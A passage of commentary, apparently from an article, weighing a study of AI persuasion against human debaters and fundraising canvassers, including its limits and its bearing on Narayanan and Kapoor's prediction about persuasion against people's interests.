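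The study's written format favours AI, because debaters usually compete by speaking, and nobody can speak 300 words in a second. Participants gave their opinions straight after the conversation, so the results don't show how long the changes lasted. The coached debaters had to write their own messages. A person who used AI to draft replies during the conversation might have matched the AI, and that is the comparison Barak and Edelman care about.

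Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was narrower. It was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and changing one's opinion on a policy isn't an example of that. The fourth experiment is a closer test, because participants were asked for real donations to the charity Save the Children. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a fundraising company. But donors may well want to help children, even though it costs them money, so this result doesn't show that AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. It is still strong evidence against a ceiling on persuasion just above the level of trained people, at least in text.
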